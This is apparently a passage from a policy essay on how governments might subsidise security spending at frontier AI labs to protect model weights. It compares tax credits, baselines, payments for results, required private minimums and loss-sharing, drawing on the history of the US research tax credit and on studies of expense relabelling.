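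The credit is also a poor fit for protecting model weights, which was only one of its designers' aims. It covers eight research areas, including fairness, alignment and data privacy, and only one is protection against attacks and unauthorized access. A lab could therefore pass the test by expanding its fairness research while cutting its spending on protecting weights. Guards, staff vetting and routine monitoring aren't research, so they probably wouldn't count. The duty to publish makes more sense for work other labs can use, such as new designs for secure hardware, than for the details of one lab's defenses, although the proposal allows redactions.

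A lab with no taxable profit would get no immediate benefit from an ordinary tax credit. Haykel suggests letting such labs claim the credit as cash or sell it.

### When the baseline moves

If the credit covers only the increase over the previous year, it costs the government much less but barely changes how much the lab spends. An extra dollar of spending this year earns 25 cents, but it also raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which reduces next year's credit by 25 cents. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that later loss is worth 22.7 cents today, so the extra dollar earns about 2 cents net. The lab in the worked example would raise its spending from $450 million to about $456 million. A lab that had already planned to go from $450 million to $750 million would still collect $75 million.

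The United States tried something close to this with its research credit. From 1981 to 1989, companies could claim 25 percent (20 percent from 1986) of their research spending above their average for the previous three years. Hall (1993), in *R&D Tax Policy During the 1980s*, explains that each extra dollar raised the baseline by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years. For a company that always paid tax, the credit would have been worth nothing if a dollar later were worth as much as a dollar now. With a 10 percent discount rate, the 25 percent credit comes to about 4 cents per extra dollar, close to the rate of around 4 percent that Hall estimated companies actually faced.

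In Hall's data, between 18 and 31 percent of companies, depending on the year, stood to lose by spending more on research. Some were below their baseline, so extra spending earned no credit now but raised their baseline later. Others were growing so fast that they reached a limit, because the credit applied to at most half of a company's current research spending. A company that spent more than twice its baseline earned only 12.5 cents on an extra dollar, and lost nearly 21 cents in later credits if its growth then slowed. A frontier lab that doubled its security budget in one year could be in the same position.

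GAO's *Tax Policy and Administration* (1989) recommended a baseline that a company's own spending would not raise. Congress made a similar change that year. From 1990, the baseline was a company's ratio of research to sales in 1984–88, multiplied by its recent sales. In Hall's data, the average incentive, weighted by research spending, rose from 3.4 to 10.5 percent, but the share of companies below their baseline, which now had no incentive, also rose from 25 to 38 percent.

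The amount of research the reform produced is less certain. Gupta, Schmidt and Hwang (2011), in *Structural Change in the Research and Experimentation Tax Credit*, found that median research intensity rose about 15.9 percent in high-tech companies and 9.4 percent in others. But Hall found an unexplained decline in research spending in 1990 and 1991, the first two years of the new baseline.

Economists also disagree about whether the original credit was worth its cost. GAO estimated that each dollar of tax revenue lost from 1981 to 1985 added 15 to 36 cents of research spending. Hall concluded that the credit added more research spending than it cost. GAO had assumed, from earlier studies, that a 10 percent fall in the price of research raises spending by 2 to 5 percent, while Hall compared companies facing different incentives and found a rise of about 10 percent. Nobody has measured how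 strongly labs' security spending responds to price, so a security credit could add more or less security spending than it costs the government.

The fixed baseline then went out of date. According to GAO's 2009 report, by 2005, 71 percent of companies claiming the research credit had historical baselines so low that a legal minimum baseline of half their current spending applied instead. More than half of the credit these companies earned was for research they would have done anyway. Many companies also lacked the records to prove what they had spent in the 1980s.

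Congress has since added a simpler version of the credit with a moving baseline, set at half of the company's average research spending over the previous three years. A company that spends an extra $1 million earns about $91,000 in credit, but loses $45,500 of that in later credits because the spending raises its baseline. The credit has been permanent since 2015 and still comes in two versions (Guenther 2022, *Federal Research Tax Credit*). After four decades, the government still has to choose between a moving baseline, which weakens the incentive, and a fixed one, which goes out of date.

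### Guessing what the lab would have spent

The right baseline is what the lab would have spent without help, which GAO says policymakers cannot know. Evaluators often cannot settle the question even for tax credits already in effect. A draft evaluation of Oklahoma's tax credit for cybersecurity workers accepts that some of the jobs would have existed anyway. It calculates that the state breaks even when the credit is responsible for at least 30.4 percent of the claimants, but it does not measure the actual share.

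If a government has to guess the baseline for the 25 percent subsidy, it should guess low. Suppose it sets the baseline at $490 million, which is $40 million too high. The lab would have to buy $40 million of security at full price before it received any subsidy, and the later savings wouldn't make up for that, so it would stay at $450 million. If the baseline were $40 million too low, the lab would still spend $527 million, and the government would pay only $10 million more than it would with the correct baseline.

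A lab benefits from a low guess, and it can argue for one or cut its spending to produce one. Suppose it learns that the government will use this year's spending as a fixed baseline for a ten-year credit of 25 percent. Each dollar it cuts this year earns it an extra 25 cents in each of the next ten years, worth about $1.54 in total today. The lab in the worked example would cut its spending from $450 million to about $264 million, and the chance of a breach that year would rise from 5 to 8 percent. In practice, a lab might postpone planned purchases, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary delays.

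Basing the baseline on a year that ended before anyone proposed the program would prevent labs from cutting security spending to lower it, though past spending is hard to reconstruct, as it was for the airline screening fee. A baseline could also come from other labs' spending, an approach regulators call yardstick competition. The comparison would be crude because there are only a few labs and they differ greatly in size.

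### Getting paid without becoming more secure

A lab can also raise its reported spending without raising its real spending. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a program that cut income tax for companies whose research spending reached a set share of revenue. Before 2008, reaching the 5 percent threshold could lower a company's tax rate from 33 to 15 percent.

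Many companies reported research spending just above the thresholds. Chinese accounts list research as a type of administrative expense. Chen and colleagues found that other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the same points, as would be expected if companies had relabelled existing expenses as research. They fitted a model to these patterns and estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of reported research spending.

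If the lab in the worked example relabelled on that scale, it would report about $696 million of security spending when it had spent $527 million. All of the false spending would fall above the $450 million baseline, so the government's bill would rise from $19 million to $61 million. Paying only for increases saves money when labs report accurately, but makes relabelling a larger share of the cost when they don't. A higher rate also makes relabelling more profitable. At 8/9, the lab would receive 89 cents for each dollar of ordinary engineering it passed off as security.

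The problem seems to occur in the United States as well as China. According to GAO's 2009 report, examiners proposed cutting the research credits that a group of large corporations claimed for tax years 2000 to 2003 by between 16.5 and 27.1 percent. Some of those cuts reflected honest disagreement over unclear rules. Lab security would leave even more room for dispute because it overlaps with ordinary engineering.

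Chen and colleagues find that a threshold can work better than an ordinary credit when relabelling is easy, because inspectors can concentrate on the companies that try to cross it. There are few enough AI labs to inspect them all closely under either rule, so this is a weak argument for a threshold here.

Even with honest accounts, a government can reward the wrong kind of security. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the others. For example, a teacher paid for test scores may neglect what the test doesn't measure. A flat salary can therefore produce better work than a bonus.

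Many good security measures don't involve buying anything. Suppose a lab can get the same protection by buying a $10 million monitoring system or by giving fewer researchers access to the weights, which would cost it $8 million in lost working time. Without a subsidy, it would restrict access. With a 25 percent subsidy on security purchases, the monitoring system costs the lab only $7.5 million, so it buys the system instead. The lab's reported security spending rises by $10 million and the government pays $2.5 million, but the weights are no safer than if the lab had restricted access.

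### Paying for results

If the government paid for the level of security a lab achieved rather than the amount it spent, the lab would gain nothing by relabelling other bills as security costs. The Department of Homeland Security's *Executive Order 13636* (2013), a study of how to encourage companies to improve their cybersecurity, argued against reimbursing reported expenses. It warned that such subsidies and tax credits pay for work companies would have done anyway, and that companies have little reason to keep costs down when someone else pays. It preferred a fixed grant for any company that met a set standard, since the company would then gain by finding the cheapest way to meet it. The Department of Commerce's *Recommendations to the President on Incentives for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators*, written for the same executive order, advised against studying tax incentives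 further.

The evidence behind the Homeland Security study came from utilities, research prizes and other fields, because cybersecurity had no programs of this kind to evaluate. But its reasoning fits the worked example well. Going from $450 million to $1,450 million costs the lab an extra $1,000 million and reduces its own expected loss by $333 million. A fixed payment of a little over $667 million, made only if the chance of a breach fell to 1.7 percent, would therefore be enough to make the extra spending worthwhile for the lab. The 8/9 subsidy above the baseline costs $889 million for the same result, because it covers most of every extra dollar, including the first few that the lab was almost willing to spend anyway.

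If the government offered one fixed payment, a lab far from qualifying might not try at all, while a lab close to it would get far more than it needed. The Department of Homeland Security suggested payments that rise with each improvement, perhaps with a penalty for slipping back. For AI labs, both payments and the purchasing commitments that Gekker and colleagues suggest could rise from one security level to the next.

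Government red teams could measure results by attacking the labs every quarter, as Nevo proposes, but a simple record of passes and failures would be a poor measure. Suppose each exercise has the same chance of success as real attackers have in a year, which is 5 percent against a lab spending $450 million and 1.7 percent against one spending $1,450 million. The first lab would have an 81 percent chance of getting through a year's four exercises unbeaten, and the second would have a 93 percent chance. If labs earned a bonus for a clean year, spending another $1,000 million would raise a lab's chance of earning it by only 12 percentage points.

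Payments would have to depend on something more detailed, such as how long the testers took, how many separate defenses they beat and whether anyone noticed them. These measures also give a lab more specific targets to optimize for. If it knows that testers usually start with stolen passwords, it will improve its password security first and may neglect the security of its suppliers. Testers could counter this by changing their methods without warning, but then a lab's score might fall only because that year's attack was harder.

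Government help makes a lab's own security even harder to measure. A lab in a federally guarded building may test well because of the guards, and rewarding that result would make the public pay twice for the same protection. Testers would need to separate the lab's defenses from the government's.

Governments don't yet have good enough measurements of security to pay labs for results. In March 2024, a presidential advisory committee called for tax deductions or grants for companies that adopt good cybersecurity practices, and for a new federal center to measure cybersecurity, MeriTalk reported.

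Congress could also take money back from a lab that proved insecure. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes a tax credit for AI safety research and rules that recover tax benefits from unsafe developers. In the worked example, the threat of repayment after a breach would add little to a lab's caution, because returning even $889 million would raise its $10 billion loss by less than a tenth. The threat would have more effect if inspectors could demand the money back for weak security before a breach.

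### Requiring the lab to pay first

A government could instead require the lab to spend a fixed amount of its own money on security, and the government would then pay for specified security beyond that amount. If the minimum were $450 million, the lab would keep spending what it spends now and the government would pay the other $1 billion.

The minimum could be higher than what the lab now spends. In the worked example, the lab would pay up to $783 million to take part in the program, since it would otherwise spend $450 million and face an expected loss of $500 million. If the minimum were $783 million, the government would pay $667 million, the same as with a fixed payment for results. If the government set a higher minimum, the lab would do better to refuse.

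| Rule that brings total spending to $1,450m | Government pays ($m) | Lab pays ($m) | What government has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/9 of all security spending | 1,289 | 161 | Which expenses are really for security |
| 8/9 of spending above $450m | 889 | 561 | That, and what the lab would have spent anyway |
| Everything above a private minimum of $450m | 1,000 | 450 | Whether the lab really spent its $450m on security |
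| Everything above a private minimum of $783m | 667 | 783 | That, and the most the lab would agree to pay |
| A fixed payment for cutting the chance of a breach to 1.7% | 667 | 783 | The lab's actual chance of a breach |

To choose $1,450 million as the target, the government would also have to know how much harm a breach would do to everyone else, and nobody can estimate that well.

Requiring a lab to spend a minimum dollar amount of its own money on security is easier to enforce than banning it from replacing that money with government funds. Police grants carried a similar ban on replacing local money, so auditors had to ask what a city would have done without the grant. With a minimum, auditors only have to check whether the lab spent the required amount, though they still have to decide what counts as security.

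The required sum would need to grow with the lab. Instead of a fixed $450 million, the rule could require 1.5 percent of the lab's total budget, which is the same amount when the budget is $30 billion. If the lab spent another $1 billion on chips, it would have to spend another $15 million on security, making expansion slightly more expensive. This resembles the 1989 reform of the research credit, which tied each company's baseline to its sales. The percentage could become outdated, as that baseline did, because the cost of protecting a model needn't rise in proportion to the cost of training it.

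The lab also has to believe that the government will refuse to pay if the lab doesn't contribute. That is hard to believe in the worked example, where the government is better off paying the whole bill than leaving the lab at $450 million. Officials who negotiated with one lab at a time would probably waive the minimum for any lab they considered vital. Writing the minimum into law would make the threat more credible, and Congress could go further and require every frontier lab to meet it, whether or not the lab took public money.

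### Making the lab bear the first share of a loss

When the government has promised to cover a lab's losses, it can keep the lab careful by making it pay part of every loss. This limits the harm that the promise does, but it can't raise the lab's security spending above $450 million, the amount the lab chooses when it bears its whole private loss.

How much a lab spends on security depends partly on whether it pays a deductible or a percentage of each loss. Suppose half of breaches would cost the lab $1 billion and the other half $19 billion, so the average is still $10 billion. If the lab pays the first $5 billion of any loss, it pays an average of $3 billion per breach. It then spends $224 million on security and has a 9.1 percent chance of a breach. If it pays half of every loss, it pays an average of $5 billion per breach, so it spends $304 million on security and has a 7.1 percent chance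 of a breach.

A lab that pays only the first share of a loss has no financial reason to stop a $5 billion breach from becoming a $19 billion one. A program can avoid this by making the lab pay the first few billion and then a percentage of the rest. The think tank FDD (2026) urged the Treasury to recommend a federal cyber reinsurance program with a retention (the first share), coinsurance (the percentage), a cap on what the government could owe and a way to recover the money afterwards. But insurers would pay that first share, so it would affect a lab only if the lab's own insurance policy passed some of the loss on to it.

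If a lab had to bear the first share of any loss from a breach and the government helped cover the rest, the government wouldn't need to know the lab's security budget or its chance of a breach, but it would need to know the size of the loss. After a theft of weights, the best evidence of how much business a competitor will take is the lab's own forecasts. Once the loss exceeded the lab's share, the lab would gain by inflating those forecasts.
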